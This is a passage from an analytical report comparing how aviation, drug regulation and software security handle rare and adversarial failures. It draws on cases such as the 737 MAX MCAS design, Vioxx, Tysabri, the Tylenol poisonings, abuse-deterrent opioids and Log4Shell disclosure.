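
Both papers predate the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

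Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed that pilots would recognize the movement and counter it within seconds. The major class allows a probability of failure ten thousand times higher than the catastrophic class and is exempt from the single-failure rule, so relying on one sensor was formally acceptable. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rule would have forbidden the design regardless of how unlikely a sensor failure was.

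The hazard class depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond, which Boeing hadn't tested under realistic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator sessions had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms.

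MCAS did what its requirements specified, so checking the code against them could not have caught the problem. Daniels had already seen this in lesser incidents, most of which involved software that correctly followed a requirement that was unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. MCAS was imperfect by Rushby's stricter test, which compares a program with what its requirements should have been. The crashes therefore end aviation's clean software record only if "software error" includes a wrong requirement, and it should for anyone deciding how far to trust the whole process.

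Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA cites section 115 of the Act as the reason its 2024 circular emphasizes clear documentation of certain technical details and failure modes, and of how quickly pilots respond to them. When a safety case relies on a crew's response, the maker should now verify that the system gives the warning in all relevant conditions, and that the crew will recognize it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists should also consider what happens if the crew acts wrongly or not at all. If the crew can't be relied on to respond in time, the maker has to change the task or the system.

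A simulator session that reproduces the failed sensor and all its alarms would be a natural way to do this for a system like MCAS. Even with the change, people still choose the severity class by judgement, and the FAA still assigns no probability to pilot error. The rest of the analysis, from the numerical limit to the software level, depends on that class being right.

### Components that learn from data

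Development assurance depends on someone being able to write down what the software should do. A neural network that recognizes runways gets its behaviour from example pictures, and engineers can't trace the value of any one of its millions of weights to a requirement. Coverage testing doesn't help much, because the code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions. A handful of tests can cover that code while testing very little of what the network has learned.

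The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine-learning components learning assurance. The maker first defines the conditions in which the component will operate, such as weather, light and runway type. It then shows that its training data represent those conditions, and measures the network's performance on data kept out of training. Finally, it checks that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for developing machine-learning components.

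Learning assurance again relies on measured error rates, so it is limited by what testing can show. Even testing a network on 30,000 independent pictures without a mistake would show only that its error rate is below about one in 10,000, which is far from enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. A designer who wants to use the network for such a function needs another safeguard, such as a conventional monitor that can overrule it. The measured error rate also applies only within the operating conditions the maker defined.

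### Why sabotage is outside the safety analysis

A safety analysis has to consider external events such as gusts, lightning, icing and bird strikes. The FAA circular's definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The circular doesn't explain the exclusion, but one possible reason is that deliberate attacks are hard to fit into the probability calculations. A bird strike is no more likely when the backup system has failed, but a saboteur may wait for that moment or disable both systems at once. An engineer therefore can't find the risk of losing both systems to sabotage by multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

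Aircraft now exchange data with many outside systems, which gives attackers entry points that older designs didn't have. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, lists maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, USB devices, satellite links and GPS among the possible sources of vulnerabilities. The FAA found its existing rules, including section 25.1309, "inadequate and inappropriate" for these threats. The proposal covers unauthorized electronic access, including malware, that could endanger the aircraft, but not jamming or physical attacks. Other federal agencies handle physical attacks such as cutting wires or contaminating fuel.

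Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has handled electronic attack through special conditions, rules written for a single design. It issued 68 of them on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022, each taking about 170 hours of staff time. They generally required the maker to keep intruders out of the aircraft's systems, prevent harmful changes to the equipment needed for safe operation, and set up procedures to keep the protection working in service. The FAA's 2024 proposal would turn these requirements into a general rule for large aircraft, their engines and their propellers.

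The maker would have to carry out a security risk assessment:

1. Identify the ways an attack could threaten the aircraft, looking at each system, how the systems connect, and every internal and external interface.
2. Assess how severe the effect of each would be.
3. Analyse how likely it is that someone would exploit each vulnerability.
4. Reduce the risks as far as safety requires, with one or more layers of protection.
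5. Write instructions that operators must follow to maintain the protection.

The maker has to consider systems together as well as separately, because an attack can spread from one to another. The rule doesn't cover a weakness in the device that reads passengers' credit cards unless an intruder could use it to reach something that affects safety. The FAA decides whether the maker has identified the risks and reduced them enough.

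Like the ordinary safety analysis, this assessment weighs severity against likelihood, but the proposal sets no probability limit comparable to 10^-9. The likelihood that someone exploits a vulnerability depends on who wants to and what they know, which an engineer can't measure by testing parts on a bench. The assessment's form is closer to worst-case assurance, since it starts with a search through every interface. The search is its weak point, because the maker can protect only against routes of attack that somebody has thought of.

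Europe's regulator, EASA, which had also relied on special conditions, put cybersecurity requirements into its general certification standards in July 2020. The American proposal was open for comment until October 2024 and does not appear to be in force. The FAA issued special conditions on 18 June 2026 for a Dassault business jet that Honeywell is fitting with new digital systems, according to PRIA's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks regulations. The conditions require Honeywell to protect the jet against unauthorized external access, including during maintenance. They suggest that the general rule is not in force, but they aren't conclusive, because the FAA expects to need an occasional special condition even after a general rule takes effect.

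## How drugs are approved on limited trials and watched after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts abroad approve a medicine when its benefits seem to outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, and they accept that some risks will become known only later. They have no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Most of the evidence is average-case, because companies count harms in a sample of patients, usually per patient treated or per patient-year.

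### What 1,500 patients can reveal

A company normally tests a new drug on a few dozen volunteers to find tolerable doses, then on a few hundred patients, and finally in larger trials that randomly assign people to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. In 1994 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies set common standards, agreed its E1 guideline on how many people should take a drug before approval. The guideline covers drugs that patients use for more than six months against conditions that aren't life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition, *Population Exposure* (1995), calls for about 1,500 people in all, including 300 to 600 who take the drug for six months and 100 who take it for a year.

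If nobody in a group suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives the highest rate of that harm that is still plausible. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least one case, in a group of n people, of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, calculated as 1 − 0.999^n.

| Group | People | Upper limit if no case occurs | Chance of at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
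| Anyone who took the drug | 1,500 | 0.2% | 78% |
| Took it for six months, larger group | 600 | 0.5% | 45% |
| Took it for six months, smaller group | 300 | 1% | 26% |
| Took it for a year | 100 | 3% | 10% |

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,500 people is about 14%. If two million people later take the drug, it will harm about 200 of them. EMA says in the guideline that it does not expect the trials to characterize harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

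Slow harms are even harder to find, because a one-year trial cannot detect a harm that begins in the second year of treatment, however common it is. The ICH judged that most side effects first appear within a few months, but it called the information on timing incomplete and chose 100 people for a year partly for practical reasons. Many trials are smaller and shorter than the guideline's totals might suggest. Downing, Ross and colleagues noted in 2017 that most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

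Trials can also miss a harm because it looks like ordinary illness. Severe liver injury almost never happens on its own, so FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guide for drug companies, treats a single well-documented case as a warning if it has no other likely explanation. But some people with heart disease die suddenly whether or not they take the drug, so the company needs a comparison group to detect an increase in these deaths. Most long-term safety data come from studies without a comparison group.

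The figure of 1,500 is a starting point. The E1 guideline calls for more patients or longer trials when animal studies or similar drugs suggest that harm may appear late, when the benefit is small, or when the patients already have a high risk of illness or death. It accepts fewer patients when the disease is rare. Japan was willing to approve some drugs on data from as few as 500 people because it required companies to monitor patients after approval.

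### Weighing benefit against risk for a stated use

Under American law, a company has to test whether its drug is safe under the conditions on the label, which states the disease, the dose and the patients. Doctors may also prescribe the drug off-label, for uses the approval does not cover. The label therefore corresponds to D, the distribution of ordinary use, and the regulator's judgement applies only to uses within it.

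The harm rate regulators accept depends on the drug's benefit. A regulator could well approve a drug that prevents 100 deaths and causes ten among 1,000 people with a deadly cancer. Nobody would consider approving a headache remedy that caused ten deaths per 1,000 patients, although the harm rate is the same. Aviation regulators do not make this trade for individual failures. A new autopilot function gets no extra allowance for crashes, however useful it is.

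Regulators also tolerate more uncertainty about a drug's risks when its benefit is greater. The FDA accepts smaller safety databases for drugs against life-threatening diseases, especially where no satisfactory treatment exists. It may want larger ones for a preventive vaccine, since most of the people who receive it are healthy, or for a drug that competes with a safe and effective alternative. This seems right as long as someone has measured the benefit. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets companies sell drugs for serious conditions based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, and requires further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Until those trials are done, the drug's benefit is uncertain as well as its risks.

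### Tests that look for bad cases

Drug companies run some tests that resemble worst-case assurance. The clearest example is checking whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, the part of the heart's electrical trace that shows how long the lower chambers take to contract and recover. A drug that lengthens it can set off torsade de pointes, a fast, disordered rhythm that may kill. Even among drugs that companies have withdrawn for this reason, the rhythm often affected fewer than one patient in 10,000, so ordinary trials would usually miss it.

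ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) therefore recommends a dedicated study of the QT interval, typically in healthy volunteers. If this is safe, the company gives doses that produce several times the highest exposure it expects in normal treatment. Alternatively, it may give the drug with a substance that blocks the body from clearing it, to raise the drug's level in the blood as far as such an interaction can.

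Some volunteers take a placebo, and others take a drug that reliably lengthens the interval by about five milliseconds, roughly the point at which regulators start to worry. If the researchers can't detect this known effect, failing to find one from the new drug means little. To get a negative result, the company has to show with 95% confidence that the largest average lengthening at any time after the dose is below 10 milliseconds. An estimate of 4 milliseconds with an upper limit of 8 passes, but one of 6 with an upper limit of 11 does not. A drug that fails can still win approval, but the company will almost always have to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

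Like adversarial risk, the study mixes a worst case with an average, because it pushes the dose towards its worst value but averages the effect over the volunteers. Until the company knows how the drug affects the heart, the ICH also suggests excluding people with heart failure, low potassium or a family history of the disorder, who are among the most likely to develop the rhythm. If the result is positive, later trials should include some of them. Regulators have since allowed companies, in some cases, to replace the separate study with an analysis of heart tracings from early trials that reached high enough drug levels.

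Companies look for other bad cases. The FDA wants them to examine likely combinations with other medicines and supplements, such as an antidepressant taken with St John's wort. It also suggests using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, to anticipate mistakes by nurses and pharmacists. For instance, someone may inject a concentrated drug without diluting it if it comes in a ready-made syringe. All of these tests cover only dangers that someone thought of beforehand. Regulators depend on monitoring after approval to find the rest.

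### Reports from doctors and patients

Post-market surveillance, the search for harms after a drug goes on sale, begins with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send to the regulator when they suspect that a drug caused harm. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for these reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It replaces seven databases that received about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. The agency now publishes the reports in real time instead of quarterly.

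The reports show how many people complained of a harm but not how many took the drug, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from them. The FDA has not verified the information in them either, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system* notes. Analysts get around the missing denominator by asking whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In this imaginary database of a million reports, drug A is the one under suspicion:

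| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (4,995 ÷ 999,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Liver failure appears six times as often among reports about drug A as among reports about other drugs. If drug A were typical, the analyst would expect about five such reports, not 30. Drug A and liver failure easily meet one common rule for flagging a drug and a harm, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a difference too large to attribute to chance.

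This does not mean that drug A multiplies the risk of liver failure by six, because doctors may give it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If a news story about rashes prompts another 1,000 people to report a rash from drug A, liver failure falls to 1.5% of the drug's reports and the ratio drops to 3.

Regulators use the ratio to decide what to investigate, and some investigations clear the drug. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a guide from a technology vendor, gives the example of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Concern arose in 2023, but a later analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm it.

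Spontaneous reports work best for rare and striking harms, because a doctor who sees one suspects the drug. A heart attack in a 70-year-old seldom raises that suspicion. To find an increase in a common illness, regulators need to know how many people took the drug and how often similar people fall ill without it.

### Searching insurance records

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could look for such increases in the records of at least 100 million people. The system, Sentinel, mainly uses insurance claims, which show the drugs that pharmacies dispensed and the illnesses that doctors treated. Insurers keep the records on their own computers in a common format. The Sentinel Operations Center sends each insurer the same program, the insurer runs it on its own data, and the centre combines the resulting summaries, according to its report *An Assessment of the Sentinel System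 (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

By October 2025, the database held 405 million patient records with both drug and medical coverage, though someone who changes insurer may appear twice (Sentinel Initiative, 2025). About 139 million members were still adding new data. If one in 1,000 of them took a certain drug, Sentinel could follow about 139,000 patients. If none of those patients suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate, by the rule of three, would be about one in 46,000, compared with one in 500 for the 1,500 people in the trials.

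Sentinel has become part of the approval process. Before the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after approval, it has to decide whether spontaneous reports and Sentinel would be enough. If they would, the agency does the study itself. It did so for ustekinumab, which suppresses part of the immune system, and concluded that the label already adequately described the risk of serious infection in Crohn's disease. Another case began with one published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to see how often this happened in children, weighed other evidence, and added the risk to the labels.

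Sentinel has been modestly useful. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes and one withdrawal. Analyses that confirm a drug is safe are also valuable, even though they don't lead to label changes. In 17 studies between 2022 and 2024, the FDA concluded, partly from Sentinel's evidence, that it did not need to act.

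Most of these studies test an existing suspicion. Sentinel can also scan for unexpected harms, but by the end of 2024 this had produced two statistical alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the lack of clinical detail as a main limitation. For example, a claim may show that a patient visited a hospital for chest pain, but not the test results or whether the patient smoked. Without that information, an analyst can mistake a difference between patients for an effect of the drug. To fill these gaps, the Sentinel Innovation Center has built a network that links claims to medical records.

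In November 2025 the FDA described a successor to the current system, Sentinel 3.0, that would bring all the data onto one platform and let the agency's own staff analyse them directly. The FDA has since revised its plan for the Sentinel 3.0 contracts, and Sentinel 3.0 does not appear to be running yet. To prevent an interruption, the agency announced a temporary contract with the existing operator, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, in its *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (January 2026). The contract runs for six months from the end of March 2026, with options that could extend it to September 2027.

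### How often new drugs need safety action

This surveillance often leads regulators to change their view of a drug. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% had what the researchers counted as a safety event, according to RAPS, a society for drug regulation professionals. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 public safety communications. The rate varied by type of drug, from 60% for psychiatric drugs to 21.4% for cancer and blood disease drugs, Fricker reported for the news service ecancer.

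The figure looks much worse for newer cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%). For half of those 36, the first action came within 2.2 years of approval.

But the two studies counted different things. Mooghali and colleagues included new entries in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which 33 of the 52 drugs received. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications, and two left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had an event of the kind that Downing's group counted, which is close to the earlier study's 21.4% for cancer and blood drugs. The new study also had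 no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show that accelerated approval caused the problems.

When the FDA had made safety analyses part of the follow-up required for accelerated approval, 12 of 13 drugs later needed action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This suggests that people find more harms when they look for them, but the agency may have asked for those analyses because it already had doubts about the drugs.

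Severe action is much rarer. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers 214 drugs for rare diseases, which companies often test on small groups. Over a median of 6.7 years, 69% again had some safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a new or stronger boxed warning or a suspension, and none left the market permanently. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) reports that companies or the regulator withdrew 22 of the 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, or 4.2%, after a median of 1,271 days (about three and a half years). Half of the 22 had never carried a serious safety warning.

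These percentages measure how often regulators act, not how often drugs harm patients. A new warning may concern thousands of injuries or a handful, and a regulator that watches more closely will issue more warnings. The percentages do show that approval is provisional. Much of the evidence about a drug's safety comes from patients who take it in its first few years, some of whom suffer harms that the label doesn't yet mention.

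### Rofecoxib, a common harm found late

Waiting for that evidence did great harm in the case of rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The drug caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib did not harm it. The E1 guideline had described this weakness in trials that compare two drugs, which don't directly measure how often the harm occurs in people who take neither. Warnings about the heart risk reached the American and Canadian labels in April 2002.

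Merck obtained a clear answer from a trial with a different purpose. To find out whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, it gave the drug or a placebo to about 2,600 people for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at these rates:

- rofecoxib: 46 people in 3,059 patient-years, or 1.50 per 100 patient-years;
- placebo: 26 people in 3,327 patient-years, or 0.78 per 100 patient-years.

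Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. Lexchin notes that it had been the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada the year before.

The difference between the two rates is 0.72 per 100 patient-years, so a million people taking the drug for a year would suffer about 7,200 extra events. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That range depends on assumptions about doses and how ill the patients already were, but the harm would be serious even if the true number were much lower.

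This harm was common but went unnoticed for years because it doubled a risk that patients already had. The larger of the six-month groups in the E1 guideline has 600 people, who contribute 300 patient-years. At the rates in Merck's trial, they would have about 4.5 events if they took rofecoxib and 2.3 if they took placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Spontaneous reports were little help, since doctors expect heart attacks in older patients. The rule of three doesn't apply because it assumes that no case occurs. Detecting a harm that people also suffer without the drug requires measuring the increase over the normal rate, which takes a large comparison over a long time.

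The comparison of Vioxx with naproxen already gave reason for concern in 2000. More data would have helped, but Merck and the regulators also chose how to interpret an ambiguous result while millions of people took the drug. A system that relies on monitoring needs someone whose duty is to act before the evidence is conclusive.

### Natalizumab and restricted distribution

Regulators have options between leaving a drug alone and removing it permanently. Natalizumab, which Biogen and Elan sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping certain immune cells out of the brain. In its main trial it cut the relapse rate by about two thirds. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, but three months later the companies suspended sales because patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables.

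Specialists then examined the records of about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials. They confirmed three cases of PML, two of them fatal, which gives a risk of about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment. With so few cases, the true figure could have been from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. PML is almost unknown in people with healthy immune systems, so three cases were enough to implicate the drug. Rofecoxib's risk to the heart was larger in absolute terms but took far longer to establish.

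Many patients wanted natalizumab back because other treatments had failed them. In June 2006 the FDA allowed it to return under a programme that doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients had to join. A nurse has to ask about new symptoms before each infusion, and the prescribing doctor has to reassess the patient regularly. At first the drug was also labelled for use on its own, because both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had been taking a second drug that affects the immune system.

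Patients still developed PML under the programme. By early 2012 researchers had counted 212 cases among about 100,000 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, twice the original estimate. Because the companies followed these patients closely, they learned who was most at risk. In patients without antibodies to the virus behind PML, the estimated risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000. It was 11.1 per 1,000 in patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. The average of 2.1 combined groups whose risks differed more than a hundredfold. Doctors could use a blood test to choose patients at lower risk or stop treatment in time.

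The FDA has used similar reasoning for other drugs. In 2013 it had ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, taken off the market because of life-threatening blood clots, but the drug returned two months later for a narrower group of patients for whom its benefits outweighed the risks, as Fan and colleagues recount. For years, American pharmacists could dispense clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, only if the patient had regular blood tests. The FDA ended that requirement in June 2025, after a review that drew on Sentinel data about how patients used the drug and whether they had the tests.

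Controlled distribution works because patients can get each dose only through a pharmacist or nurse. It also requires the people who handle the drug to cooperate, and some of the worst harms from medicines involve people who don't.

### Poisoned Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, an ordinary painkiller. Someone had opened capsules, put potassium cyanide in them and returned the bottles to shops. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles.

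No clinical trial could have predicted the poisonings, and the drug's excellent safety record was irrelevant to them. Within weeks, the FDA required most non-prescription medicines to have packaging that would show if someone had opened it, such as a sealed wrapper or a foil membrane under the cap. The requirement applied to every package, however unlikely anyone was to poison it. A regulator working from averages might have left the packaging unchanged, because the deaths were very few compared with the number of capsules people had swallowed safely.

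Tamper-resistant packaging protected against only one kind of attack, and it relied on the buyer to notice signs of tampering. In 1986 a woman in New York State died from cyanide in Tylenol capsules that had come in the new packaging. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling non-prescription capsules and replaced them with solid tablets of the same shape, which are much harder to adulterate. The FDA later changed the packaging's name from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident". The new name was sensible because a seal doesn't stop a determined poisoner. It does make most attempts easier to detect and poisoning a product on a shelf less attractive.

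### OxyContin and abuse-deterrent design

The person who defeats the design of an opioid tablet is usually the one who takes the drug. OxyContin tablets contain oxycodone, a strong painkiller, and release it over about twelve hours. Users discovered that crushing the original tablet released the whole dose at once and let them snort or inject it. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced the original with a tablet that is hard to crush and turns into a gel in water.

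In guidance finalized in 2015, the FDA asks for tests of such products that differ from those for an ordinary drug. Laboratory staff try to crush, heat and dissolve the tablet with tools and solvents that a user might have. Recreational drug users then take the tampered product under supervision and rate how much they like it. Finally, the company has to study whether abuse falls in the real world. The first two steps test for the worst case among known methods, and the third measures an average.

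There is good evidence that the new tablet reduced abuse of OxyContin itself. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt surveyed about 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years after it. Calls to poison centres about OxyContin abuse also fell. In 2020 most members of an FDA advisory panel agreed that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but they were not persuaded that it had reduced overdoses.

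The doubts about overdoses arise because users had alternatives. In the same survey, heroin use nearly doubled. Among people who described how they had responded to the new tablet, 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, and 24% had found a way to defeat the design. Heroin deaths in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. Evans, Lieber and Power found that heroin deaths began to climb in the month after the new tablet appeared, and climbed faster where people had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented, one more person died from heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula also found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most.

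At the same time, the authorities were closing clinics that handed out opioids freely, which may also have pushed users towards heroin, and from about 2013 dealers increasingly mixed heroin with the far more potent fentanyl. These changes make the exact toll uncertain, but they explain less well why the increase began when it did and why it followed earlier OxyContin misuse. On present evidence, the new design made the tablet harder to misuse but did less to protect people who were already dependent. The strongest remaining argument for it is that it may stop some people from ever progressing to snorting or injecting, a benefit that could take many years to appear in the death figures.

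When a drug becomes harder to misuse in one way, people may switch to another way of taking it, as they did with Opana ER, a slow-release form of the opioid oxymorphone. In 2012 its maker, Endo, introduced a tablet that was harder to crush. Snorting became less common, but users learned to prepare the new tablet for injection, and some shared needles. In 2015 health officials identified 181 HIV infections in an outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, a rural area that had previously recorded very few cases. Nearly nine in ten of the patients said they had injected the drug.

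In 2013 the FDA refused to let Endo describe its Opana ER tablet as abuse-deterrent, because the evidence was too weak, but it left the drug on sale. In June 2017 it asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid painkiller from the market because of abuse, and Endo agreed the following month. Patients who took the tablets as directed were no worse off than before, but the FDA based its request on the harm to people who injected them, a use no label had ever allowed for.

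## How software is released with known kinds of flaw and repaired after disclosure

A software maker can usually sell a program without anyone's permission and without showing how often it will fail. Makers know that their code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, and they often know which recurring kinds, called vulnerability classes, to expect. In one class, a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The Morris worm used such a flaw to spread across the early internet in 1988, and programmers still make the same mistake. The usual procedure for getting vulnerabilities repaired is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds one tells the maker first and publishes the details after a repair or a deadline.

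### Log4Shell from discovery to repair

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, such as a user logging in. In July 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature from a member of the public. The feature made Log4j treat certain text in a message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Programs often record text that strangers type, so an attacker could enter an instruction pointing to a machine he controlled, and the victim's server would fetch code from it and run it.

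Nobody reported the problem for eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, gives the dates of what followed:

- **24 November 2021:** An engineer at Alibaba Cloud emails the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j, with a description of the flaw and a working demonstration.
- **29 November:** Apache starts reviewing a repair in public, having decided that Log4j has too many users for secrecy to be practical.
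- **1 December:** Someone uses the flaw for the first known time, apparently to test the engineer's demonstration.
- **5 and 6 December:** Apache adds the repair to the code and prepares a test version.
- **9 December:** A Chinese security company posts a partly hidden screenshot of an attack on the messaging service WeChat.
- **10 December:** Apache releases the repaired version early and publishes the flaw's CVE number, CVE-2021-44228. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw its own number.
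- **14 to 28 December:** Apache releases three more versions as researchers find further flaws in Log4j.

Five days after the leak, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Defenders had no list of programs that contained Log4j, so they had to search for them. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, roughly 16 years of work for one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, reported in late 2025 that about 13% of that year's Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

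The Board also found fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted, and knew of none that had seriously damaged critical infrastructure. But no organization collects reliable figures on such attacks, and many victims keep no records. Drug regulators, by contrast, receive millions of reports of suspected harm a year.

The company that posted the screenshot may have worked out the flaw from Apache's public test version, although the Board couldn't confirm this. Any released repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new.

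### The 90-day deadline

Without a deadline, a maker can leave a reported flaw open for years. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a compromise that gives the maker 90 days to release a patch before the team publishes the technical details. From 2021, if the maker met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days after the patch's release so that users could install it. The 
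details of a flaw patched on day 20, for example, were published on day 50.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortened the 90-day deadline to seven days for flaws that attackers were already using. In July 2025, the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after each report (Willis, 2025). These announcements left out the technical details.

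Project Zero has rarely extended its disclosure deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ page the team has since updated, lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases. The longest, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, ran to 216 days. The team also says its deadlines made one maker respond 40% faster. In 2022 it reported that makers' average time to fix the flaws it found had fallen to 52 days in 2021, from about 80 days three years earlier. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, but a firm deadline plausibly explains part of the improvement.

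### Which flaws to repair first

Organizations can't install every patch at once. Many rank flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and those from 9.0 as critical. In version 3.1, Log4Shell gets 3.9 for ease of attack, since an attacker needs no account and no help from a user. It gets 6.0 for impact, since the attacker can take over the server and reach other systems from it. For flaws that reach other systems, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08:

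(3.9 + 6.0) × 1.08 ≈ 10.7, which the system caps at 10.0

A high score doesn't mean anyone is attacking the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days, based on its characteristics and recent attack data. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on the 139,473 flaws in the CVE catalogue on 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, its data partners saw attacks on 3,852 of these.

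| Rule for choosing flaws | Flaws to repair | Chosen flaws that were attacked | Share of all attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

The EPSS rule requires less than a twentieth of the work but misses 1,417 attacked flaws, compared with 686 for the CVSS rule. EPSS is an average-case tool that predicts what attackers in general will do. An attacker with a particular target may choose a flaw because its low score has led the target to leave it open. Relying on severity has a similar weakness. Medium-severity flaws made up 6% of the flaws attackers used to steal passwords and keys in 2026 but drew 23% of the recorded attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026).

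Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list had about 1,480 entries at the end of 2025. In June 2026 CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines and told organizations to begin with flaws under attack and machines exposed to the internet, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*.

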